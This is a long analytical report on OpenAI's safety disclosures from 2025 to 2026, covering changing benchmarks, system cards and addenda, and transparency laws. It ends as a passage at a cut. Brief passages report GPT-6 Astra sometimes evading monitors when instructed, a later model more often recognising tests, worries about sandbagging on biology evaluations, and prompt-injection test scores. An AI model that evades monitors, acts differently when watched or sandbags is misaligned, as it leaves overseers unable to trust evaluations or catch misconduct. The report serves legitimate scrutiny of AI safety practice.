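OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes are a better clue. On 14 May 2025, OpenAI used them to direct readers to the hub for GPT-4.1's detailed safety results. When it released o3-pro four weeks later, it directed them to o3's system card because the two models share an underlying model. The notes run to the end of May 2026 and cover dozens of launches, updates and retirements, but OpenAI didn't mention the hub in them again. It could have updated the hub without announcing it there, but if the hub had been the usual place to look up a new model's safety scores, the release notes would have been an obvious place to mention it.

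OpenAI did publish before-and-after scores for at least one change to an existing model, but in an addendum rather than on the hub. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. The addendum from that month gives SimpleQA results for the August and October versions of GPT-5. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The differences are small, but OpenAI had said the hub was for this kind of comparison over time.

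### Why OpenAI changed the tests

OpenAI had warned from the start that the tests would change. On the hub, it gave saturation as a reason for regularly updating its methods.

The standard refusal set was the clearest case. In February 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 scored within 0.01 of each other on it. On the harder set, OpenAI reported 0.92 for o1, 0.85 for GPT-4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. The standard set alone would not have shown that o1 was better at refusing difficult requests.

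In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote that the standard set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety. It said it would stop publishing the set "in the near future" and share Production Benchmarks instead, and repeated this in the GPT-5 card in August.

Production Benchmarks consist of conversations modelled on how people use OpenAI's products. They cover several languages, as the standard set does, but most have many turns, so a model has to keep refusing as the conversation develops. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and expected lower scores. As in the standard set, an autograder checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and the measure is called not_unsafe.

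As OpenAI intended, the new set revealed a large difference between models that was not visible on the standard set. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent and o3 performed equally well on the standard set, but on Production Benchmarks, the agent scored 0.803 for threatening harassment and o3 scored 0.672.

OpenAI apparently didn't remove the old set from the hub immediately. The tutorial lists it alongside Production Benchmarks and notes that it was largely saturated. Keeping both was better for anyone following a model over time, because they could still compare the old scores with newer ones.

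### How a new test breaks a comparison

The agent card includes results from both sets, which makes it possible to see what happens when one replaces the other:

| Category | ChatGPT agent, standard set | ChatGPT agent, Production Benchmarks | o3, Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |
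| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |

A reader who noted the agent's score of 1.000 for non-violent illicit activity and came back after OpenAI had swapped the tests would find a score of 0.826. Because the category and the measure would have the same names, the model would seem to have gone from never giving a forbidden answer to giving one about 17% of the time, even though only the questions had changed.

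Someone could also make the opposite mistake by comparing the agent's 0.826 with an older model's 0.99 from the hub in May 2025 and concluding that the older model was safer. The older model might have done much worse on the agent's questions, on which o3 scored 0.739.

A test can also change while keeping its name. On the hub, OpenAI scored StrongReject by goodness@0.1, which counts only the jailbreaks that worked best. In May 2025, no model scored above 0.85, including o3. In the agent card two months later, o3 scored between 0.986 and 0.997 on StrongReject. OpenAI had switched to a much more forgiving measure, not_unsafe for each category of prompt, and o3 had probably not become much harder to jailbreak.

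"Production Benchmarks" also came to have two meanings. One version used conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026, OpenAI piloted a second version based on conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, with details that could identify users removed. Only the second version's failure rate estimates how often something goes wrong in practice, and it will usually be far lower than the first's.

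Scores also depend on test conditions. With web browsing, o3 got 95.4% of SimpleQA questions right in the agent card. The best score on the hub, where models had to answer from memory, was 59%. OpenAI explained this difference clearly. In the same card, OpenAI also compared the agent with its deep research model on questions in several languages, after making the grader stricter. It estimated that deep research would score about 3% lower under the new grader but left the old numbers in the table, so even columns within that table may not be fully comparable.

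The grading rules also change. OpenAI based not_unsafe partly on its Model Spec, which it revised in September, October and December 2025. The October revision extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. The same answer encouraging a user's delusion might therefore have passed in May and failed in November.

In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update released on 6 August, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones unless they appear in the same table, because policies, graders, datasets and other details change. It added that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

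By then, OpenAI had replaced the hub's original tests in most areas. In the card, it tests for forbidden content with Production Benchmarks. Its jailbreak test uses simulated attackers who adapt and escalate over a conversation, and OpenAI reports how often the model resists them in the worst case. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive". To test for invented facts, it uses difficult questions from real conversations, answers that users had flagged as wrong, and hard medical, legal and financial prompts. A developer moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 therefore could not tell which model was safer by comparing the hub's May 2025 scores with those in the card.

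OpenAI was right to replace a test on which nearly every model scored 0.99, because the results barely distinguished one model from another. Running older models on each new test keeps results comparable over time, and OpenAI does this to a limited extent in its cards. The August 2026 card compares the new models' refusals with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they were replacing in ChatGPT. Most ChatGPT users can learn what they need to know about the change from that comparison, but it doesn't help someone still using a model from a year earlier.

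Results from two cards can be linked through a model that appears in both only if it is the same version in each and the tests measure much the same thing. OpenAI's warning means that neither can be safely assumed. If A did better than B in one card and B did better than C in another, a reader therefore can't safely conclude that A is probably safer than C.

The hub could have solved this problem better than any series of cards, because it showed many models on one page. OpenAI would have had to run each new test on the older models too. Programs do the grading, so this should have been fairly easy while OpenAI still offered those models. GPT-4.1 was in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, so OpenAI had plenty of time to run Production Benchmarks on it. It is unknown whether OpenAI did so and put the results on the hub.

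The system cards also began to cover subjects outside the hub's original four kinds of test. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that its baseline safety tests now included emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health, which covers users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. Both subjects are close to the problems behind the sycophancy episode of April 2025. The tutorial mentions neither, and still describes the same four groups of tests as in May 2025. This is some evidence that OpenAI developed its system cards faster than the hub.

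### From the hub to the Deployment Safety site

OpenAI later opened a separate site, Deployment Safety, for its system cards and addenda. It was online by 20 March 2026, when an OpenAI page about GPT-5 already linked to it. The dates on its documents don't show when the site opened, because OpenAI also added older cards, including the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI seems to have stopped adding system cards to the list on its main safety page between 5 February and 5 March, and to have relied on the new site from then on. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded the page's text on 24 and 28 May. In both versions, the newest card listed is for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on 5 February. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from 5 March, is missing. A link just before the list invites readers to "Explore the deployment safety hub". In December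 2025, OpenAI still posted the card for GPT-5.2 on its main website, as OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

The "deployment safety hub" is built differently from the Safety Evaluations Hub, although the link's wording makes it sound like the same site renamed. The older hub let readers choose a test and see many models' results on it, while the new site is a collection of documents, most of which cover a single launch each. ConductAtlas's May record of the safety page shows no separate link to the older hub, but OpenAI had promoted that hub in its brochure seven months earlier. According to ConductAtlas, the page still had the "deployment safety hub" link in early September.

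On the new site's home page, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI promises to share "how deployed models perform in evaluations" and the steps it takes to improve over time, a description that would also have fit the old site. As of 24 November 2026, the page listed recent system cards and addenda and linked to OpenAI's safety approach, transparency reports and research, but did not mention the Safety Evaluations Hub.

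It is unclear whether the hub's old address still works, redirects to the new site or leads to a page that OpenAI no longer updates. This matters little for most models, because their system cards include similar kinds of scores, but GPT-4.1 has no system card. If the hub is gone, the main official record of that model's safety scores is gone too, and the remaining sources are the results OpenAI published in its joint exercise with Anthropic and any scores journalists copied in May 2025.

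## Which later OpenAI models got safety documents, mid-2025 to December 2026

GPT-4.1's release without a safety document turned out to be an exception. OpenAI published some kind of safety document for most of the models it is known to have released between mid-2025 and December 2026, including small, cheap ones that it didn't present as frontier models. But some of these documents are only a few pages long, and one has 70 pages before it discusses severe risks, so readers can infer fairly little about what OpenAI tested from the fact that a model has one.

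### What the Deployment Safety site holds

Each document on the Deployment Safety site has a title, a publication date, a link to a PDF version and a list of sections. Every section has its own web address, so readers can link directly to the jailbreak results, for example. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, follows this layout. It opens with a change log and a safety overview, then covers training data, internal use of the models, severe risks and safeguards.

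The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an improvement on the older cards. The card came out on 3 September, and the log had six entries by the end of the month. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart it thought was confusing and added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. On 22 September, it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Anyone who had quoted the launch scores could learn from the log that those scores were wrong.

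In June 2026, OpenAI's site map had pages for 18 documents. The earliest models and products they cover are deep research, GPT-4o's image generator and o3, all from early 2025, and the latest numbered model is GPT-5.5. The map had no page for GPT-4.1, and none is known to have appeared since. On its own, this is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 has no separate system card, because the map also lacked pages for GPT-5.5 Instant and for GPT-4.5, which has a full system card elsewhere. But it is consistent with OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card.

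The list of updates on the site's home page is no more complete. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI listed eight documents there. Three were for updates to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which are not the company's flagship models. The others were for GPT-6 Cyber, an image generator, a voice model, a life-sciences model called GPT-Rosalind-6, and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The GPT-6.2 card was missing, although OpenAI had published it a week earlier.

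None of the eight documents was for a new general-purpose flagship. In April 2025, OpenAI had treated the fact that a model wasn't at the frontier as a reason not to publish a safety document. Eighteen months later, it was publishing them for routine updates to its cheaper models.

### A ledger of documents and gaps

The table below sorts releases into four groups. Those in the first group have a full card, meaning a stand-alone document with its own section on severe risks. Those in the second have an addendum, an appendix or a shorter document, including those that OpenAI called updates. For the third group, OpenAI relied on another model's card, and the fourth group has no known card or addendum. Where the only evidence of a document is the June 2026 site map or the November list, the table gives the month of that source as the latest possible date.

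| Date | Model or product | Document |
|---|---|---|
| **Full card** | | |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | System card |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | System card |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | System card |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex | A card for each |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | System card |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | System card |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | System card |
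| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | One card for all three |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | System card |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | System card |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | One card for both |
| **Addendum, appendix or shorter document** | | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5's mini and nano versions | Mostly in an appendix to the GPT-5 card |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5-Codex | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
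| 27 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, version of 3 October | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Short document |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Appendix to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6, August update | Update that relies on the GPT-5.6 card |
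| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| 29 September 2026 | dots, a set of always-on agents | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | Update |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, second October update | Addendum |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
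| **Covered by another model's card** | | |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | Release notes pointed to the o3 card |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI relied on results for the standard model |
| **No card or addendum found** | | |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | Scores for GPT-4.1 on the hub a month later |
| June 2025 | A revised o4-mini, withdrawn within a week | A notice without scores |

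The table leaves out some OpenAI releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol and several image, video and voice products. Versions that OpenAI offers only to developers, or replaces after a few weeks, are the hardest to find because they may not appear in the site's lists. These are also the releases most like GPT-4.1, so there may be more than the two gaps the table shows.

OpenAI mostly published its system cards on time. For example, it published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it released the model. It published the GPT-5.6 card during a limited preview, while it was still testing the models and working with partners toward a wider release. That was early by the standard it described to Zvi Mowshowitz in February 2025, under which it did not have to publish safety information until a broader release.

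The longest known delay in the table after GPT-4.1 was 24 days, for an update to ChatGPT's default model meant to help users in distress. OpenAI released the update on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and published the addendum on 27 October. Until then, people were using the new version without any published test results for it.

The gpt-oss card is also relevant to the earlier dispute about fine-tuned models. OpenAI released the weights of both gpt-oss models, so anyone could retrain them. According to the site map, the card has sections on biological, chemical and hacking tests of "adversarially fine-tuned" versions, and lists which recommendations from outside experts OpenAI adopted and which it did not. Readers of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework would have expected this for models with released weights.

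### Small models and everyday models

The smallest GPT-5 model offers the clearest comparison with April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) pairs each new model with its predecessor, and lists GPT-4.1 nano as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-nano, a small, fast version "made for developers". The system card gave gpt-5-thinking-nano the safety document that GPT-4.1 nano never had. The larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are not on the list.

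The small models' scores are another reason to test them separately. OpenAI ran three sizes of the GPT-5 reasoning model on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, without web access. The last column below is correct only if both rates are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Right | Invented an answer | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
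| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |

The largest model gave the most correct answers and also the most made-up ones, because it almost always attempted an answer. Training matters more than size here, since o4-mini was right about as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave a made-up answer 75% of the time.

The same is true of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well three models resisted such attacks when using search and other tools. Sol, the flagship, scored 0.910. Terra, a cheaper model, did better at 0.946, and Luna, the cheapest, scored 0.897. A business that switched from Sol to save money could therefore have gained or lost some protection, depending on which model it chose.

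Of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI evaluated only Sol with deployment simulation, a new method that estimates how often a model will break the rules in ordinary use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and grades the new replies automatically. It estimated that Sol would violate the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI gave no such estimate for Terra and Luna, only scores on deliberately difficult prompts, and said it was still extending deployment simulation to more models.

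By November 2026, OpenAI no longer limited safety documents to models it called "frontier". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called Astra "our new frontier model" and described Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI covered both models in one card and rated each separately for severe risks, though under the argument it had used for GPT-4.1, it might have published a card for Astra alone.

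According to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined that both models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework's highest, and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Sol's ratings gave OpenAI good reason to document it, even though OpenAI marketed it as an everyday model.

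This weakens the comparison with GPT-4.1, which as far as anyone knows was far below all of those thresholds. Sol's card doesn't prove that OpenAI would now document a model that poses no severe risk. GPT-5.3 Instant is a better test. The site map lists only seven section pages for it, covering forbidden content, health, training data and an introduction, with no separate section on severe risks, jailbreaks or invented facts. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish a few pages of everyday safety results for a chat model without assessing its severe risks at length there. It could have done the same for GPT-4.1, and by Johannes Heidecke's account it already had the results.

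The change may be due partly to new disclosure laws and partly to OpenAI's models having become more dangerous. Neither would fully explain why OpenAI publishes documents like GPT-5.3 Instant's, which deals mainly with forbidden content and medical answers.

### How much a full card and a short addendum cover

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared three months after the GPT-5 card and extends it to two new models. Both count as safety documents, but the GPT-5 card is about 15 times as long as the addendum.

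| Subject | GPT-5 card, August 2025 | GPT-5.1 addendum, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 125,000 characters | About 8,500 characters |
| Training and data | A general account | None |
| Forbidden content | The standard set and Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks, with mental health and emotional reliance added |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject | StrongReject |
| Image inputs | Yes | Yes |
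| Sycophancy | A fixed test and a measurement on live traffic | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Tests with a secret and a protected phrase | None |
| Prompt injection | Three tests | None |
| Invented facts | Several tests, with and without web access | None |
| Deception | Four tests | None |
| Severe risks | Many separate tests, with safeguards | One paragraph |
| Outside assessment | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs and government testers | None |

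The paragraph on severe risks has three sentences. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the assessment of "frontier capabilities" and says it will keep treating the model as High risk for biology and chemistry. It adds that tests on nearly final versions showed no plausible chance of the model reaching High for hacking or self-improvement, but it gives no scores that would let readers check this.

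The addendum is still useful, and OpenAI was quite candid about where the new models did worse. It reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. It also reported that both new models did slightly worse in the difficult offline tests of emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. For the mental health results, it added early measurements from trials with real users and warned that they were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. However, the addendum does not show whether GPT-5.1 invented facts more or less often than GPT-5.

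The GPT-5.1 addendum is a reasonable example of what OpenAI could have published for GPT-4.1. It gives scores for forbidden content, jailbreaks and images, compares the model with its predecessors, and includes a short statement on severe risks. OpenAI could have added a similar document to the GPT-4o card in April 2025 without claiming that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. Developers would have learned more from it than from the hub a month later, which didn't cover images or severe risks.

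The GPT-5.2 document is substantial, although OpenAI called it an "update" to the GPT-5 card and wrote that its approach to safety was largely the same as before. The site map has 35 section pages for GPT-5.2, including tests of deception, hacking and biological knowledge, compared with seven for the GPT-5.1 addendum and 65 for the GPT-5 card. These counts are only a rough measure of length, because some sections are much longer than others.

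By late 2026, the shorter documents for mid-range models also gave customers more information than GPT-5.1 customers had a year earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on users under 18, agents' actions, prompt injection, health and invented facts. It also has several tests of whether the model respects restrictions and reports honestly to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for a routine October update, covers most of the same subjects.

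The GPT-6 Astra card, at the other extreme, is about twice as long as the GPT-5 card. According to its table of contents, pages 7 to 20 cover forbidden content, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and invented facts. The next 50 pages cover alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions and is honest about its actions) and monitorability (how well people can detect misconduct by reading the model's reasoning). The assessment of severe risks begins on page 71.

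The kinds of test on the original hub would therefore have filled only a small part of this card. Much of what OpenAI now thought important to disclose about a leading model was hard to reduce to one score per model. For instance, it wrote that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try, which a table of refusal rates would not have shown.

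Specialised models get documents that suit their purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers chemistry and genomics, and includes many tests on viruses, proteins and laboratory protocols. For two voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, OpenAI adapted its forbidden-content tests and compared the two models with those that had powered ChatGPT's voice mode. GPT-4.1 was also somewhat specialised, since OpenAI sold it mainly for coding, and a short addendum could have focused on that.

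### Updates to models already in use

A system card describes particular versions of a model, and those can be replaced quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on 7 August 2025, and by 15 August there was a newer version of the chat model. OpenAI gave scores for the 15 August version in the October addendum, as the baseline for the 3 October version.

The GPT-5.1 addendum shows how much results can depend on which earlier version a model is compared with. On the difficult tests of forbidden content, GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category. Compared with the October version, it did slightly worse on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. To its credit, OpenAI published both comparisons, though the August comparison alone would have made GPT-5.1 Instant look like a clear improvement.

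*Silent Updates*, the paper on post-release disclosure, found this kind of history hard to reconstruct from OpenAI's documents. A reader can follow GPT-5 Instant from August to November only because OpenAI happened to label the versions by date in two addenda. Most later cards include only OpenAI's general warning about scores for older models, so a score can change between two cards without any document explaining when the model changed or why.

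OpenAI did better in August 2026, when it updated GPT-5.6. It published new safety results, confirmed that the updated models used the safeguards described in the July card, and included its first tests for users under 18. It also explained how much reasoning it had allowed in each kind of test. For forbidden content and mental health, it used the lowest setting available to users, because most conversations use it. For dangerous capabilities, it used the highest setting, to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

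### The Pro versions

OpenAI sells some models in a Pro version, which uses more computation for each answer. GPT-5 Pro is the standard GPT-5 reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", a technique that runs several lines of reasoning on the same question at once and draws the final answer from them. This should improve answers to hard questions without changing the trained model.

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it had not repeated its safety tests for the Pro version. It considered the standard model's results "strong proxies" because the two versions differ only in one setting. It gave no figures to show how close the results were. OpenAI had used similar reasoning for o3-pro in June 2025.

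The argument is fairly good for refusals. If a model has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, running it several times in parallel probably won't make it comply, though a small test to confirm this would be better.

It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, since the purpose of the Pro version is to solve problems that the standard one can't. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking exercise in 10% of attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and the system always selects a successful one if there is one, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real gains will usually be smaller, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the system won't always select the best one. But a standard model could score safely below a threshold while its Pro version came much closer to it.

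In OpenAI's defence, its hacking tests for GPT-4.5 had already allowed twelve attempts at each problem, and if it did the same for GPT-5, the results include some of the benefit of repeated tries. OpenAI also treated the standard GPT-5 reasoning model as High risk for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. A somewhat stronger Pro version would probably have ended up in the same category. The gap matters more for hacking and self-improvement, where OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High.

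Steven Adler's April 2025 complaint about untested versions applies well to the Pro versions. They are easier to object to than the fine-tuned versions he mainly had in mind, because paying customers can use them as soon as they are released.

OpenAI's later practice suggests that it came to see at least part of the problem. The GPT-5.5 card says that OpenAI evaluates GPT-5.5 Pro separately when parallel computation "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. This is a better rule than the one for GPT-5, although OpenAI decides which cases qualify. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning, probably because it recognized that a result at one setting is not always a good substitute for a result at another.

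OpenAI's arguments about GPT-5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both rest on another model's results, but they are weak in different places:

| | GPT-5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model OpenAI compared it with | The standard GPT-5 reasoning model | o3 for capability, GPT-4o for ordinary safety tests |
| Relationship | Same trained model, with more computation | Different models |
| Do the severe-risk results carry over? | Only partly, because Pro is more capable | Mostly, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 |
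| Do the refusal results carry over? | Probably | Not reliably, as the StrongReject scores showed |
| Where OpenAI explained its decision | In the GPT-5 card, at launch | In answers to reporters and later in Heidecke's posts |

OpenAI had a stronger case for skipping severe-risk tests of GPT-4.1 than of GPT-5 Pro, because reassuring results for a strong model also apply to a weaker one, but not vice versa. Its case for skipping everyday safety tests was weaker for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5 Pro, because GPT-4.1 was a different model and needed its own scores.

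OpenAI was more open about GPT-5 Pro. At launch, it said which tests it hadn't repeated and why, so readers could disagree with the decision.

### What outside testers and readers made of the documents

The longer cards include findings that outside groups produced or helped produce. For GPT-5.5, the site map has sections on tests by SecureBio (biological risks), Irregular (hacking) and Apollo Research (sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test), and on work by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute and Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra, and Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested its resistance to prompt injection.

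The shorter documents have much less outside assessment, and the GPT-5.1 addendum and the GPT-5.3 Instant document have no section on it. That is understandable for small updates, since outside testing takes time and testers have to choose what to test, but users of those models have only OpenAI's own account.

Even detailed results can be difficult to check. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reviewed the card's section on biological capabilities (pages 7 to 22 of the PDF) and found several tests that were new to him. One of them, Bio-Probe, asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. Using unpublished results is sensible because the model can't have seen the answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

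Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI for publishing nothing about GPT-4.1's safety. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, he praised the company for admitting that Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement "rather than dodging", and for plainly reporting that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse before OpenAI adjusted the models.

Mowshowitz's main worry was whether the results could be trusted. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thought this would make evaluations increasingly misleading, and he also worried that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. While the GPT-4.1 dispute was about OpenAI withholding results it already had, OpenAI published a great deal about GPT-6.2, and readers still couldn't be sure that the model would behave the same way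 outside the tests.

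## Disclosure laws and whether they would cover a model like GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its pledges were voluntary and vague enough that it could decide whether the model needed a system card. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of this reporting mandatory. Their rules depend heavily on training compute, so GPT-4.1 can be roughly checked against them. California's law probably would not require a report on such a model. European law probably would require documents, but the public would see few of them.

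### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer later makes to an earlier model.

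A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI passes the revenue test, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, put the company's 2024 revenue at around $3.7 billion.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework.

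The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law does not require companies to publish refusal rates, jailbreak scores or rates of invented facts.

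Releasing a model through an API counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not. OpenAI could therefore probably have run its anonymous two-week preview of GPT-4.1 without a report. A company can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. At its 2024 revenue, OpenAI would earn $1 million in under three hours. The law's deadline matters more than the fine, because the earlier pledges set no deadline for these reports. Publishing a system card as late as GPT-4o's would violate SB 53 if the law covered the model.

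### What the EU requires, and who sees it

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

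Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Most of the paperwork under the Act and the code goes to regulators or to business customers:

| Document | Who receives it | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training, testing and energy use | The EU's AI Office, on request | All general-purpose models |
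| Documentation on capabilities, limitations and integration | Businesses building on the model | All general-purpose models |
| Summary of the training content | The public | All general-purpose models |
| Notification, with an estimate of training compute | The Commission | Models with systemic risk |
| Safety and security report, under the code | The AI Office | Models with systemic risk |
| Summarised version of that report, under the code | The public, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |

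The second row would have mattered most to GPT-4.1's first customers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider must offer this documentation without being asked, and that it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data. A business replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would therefore have been entitled to an account of the new model's limitations, and could have complained to the AI Office if it didn't get one. But the FAQ doesn't list safety scores, so a provider could arguably comply without revealing how easily users can jailbreak the model.

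The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, that fine could be far larger than California's.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that the bill might bring the two states' rules into line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, it does not require companies to disclose anything when they release a model. Once in force, it will probably apply to a model like GPT-4.1 in the same way as SB 53.

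### How much compute GPT-4.1 used

OpenAI has never published a figure for the computation used to train GPT-4.1. The best outside source is Epoch AI's list of models whose training probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch includes GPT-4.1 but gives no number and labels the entry "speculative". It includes the model because GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

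The first reason is weak because GPT-4.1 didn't beat GPT-4.5 on everything, and good results need not come from more compute. In Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast recorded at the launch, two OpenAI researchers said much of the improvement came from new post-training techniques, which refine a model after it has learned from large amounts of general data. They also described GPT-4.1 as much smaller than GPT-4.5.

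Epoch estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It inferred this from the model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as a factor of five.

GPT-4.5 shows how badly this can go. From its scores, Epoch estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. But Epoch separately estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for turning such figures into compute:

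C = N × L × H × U

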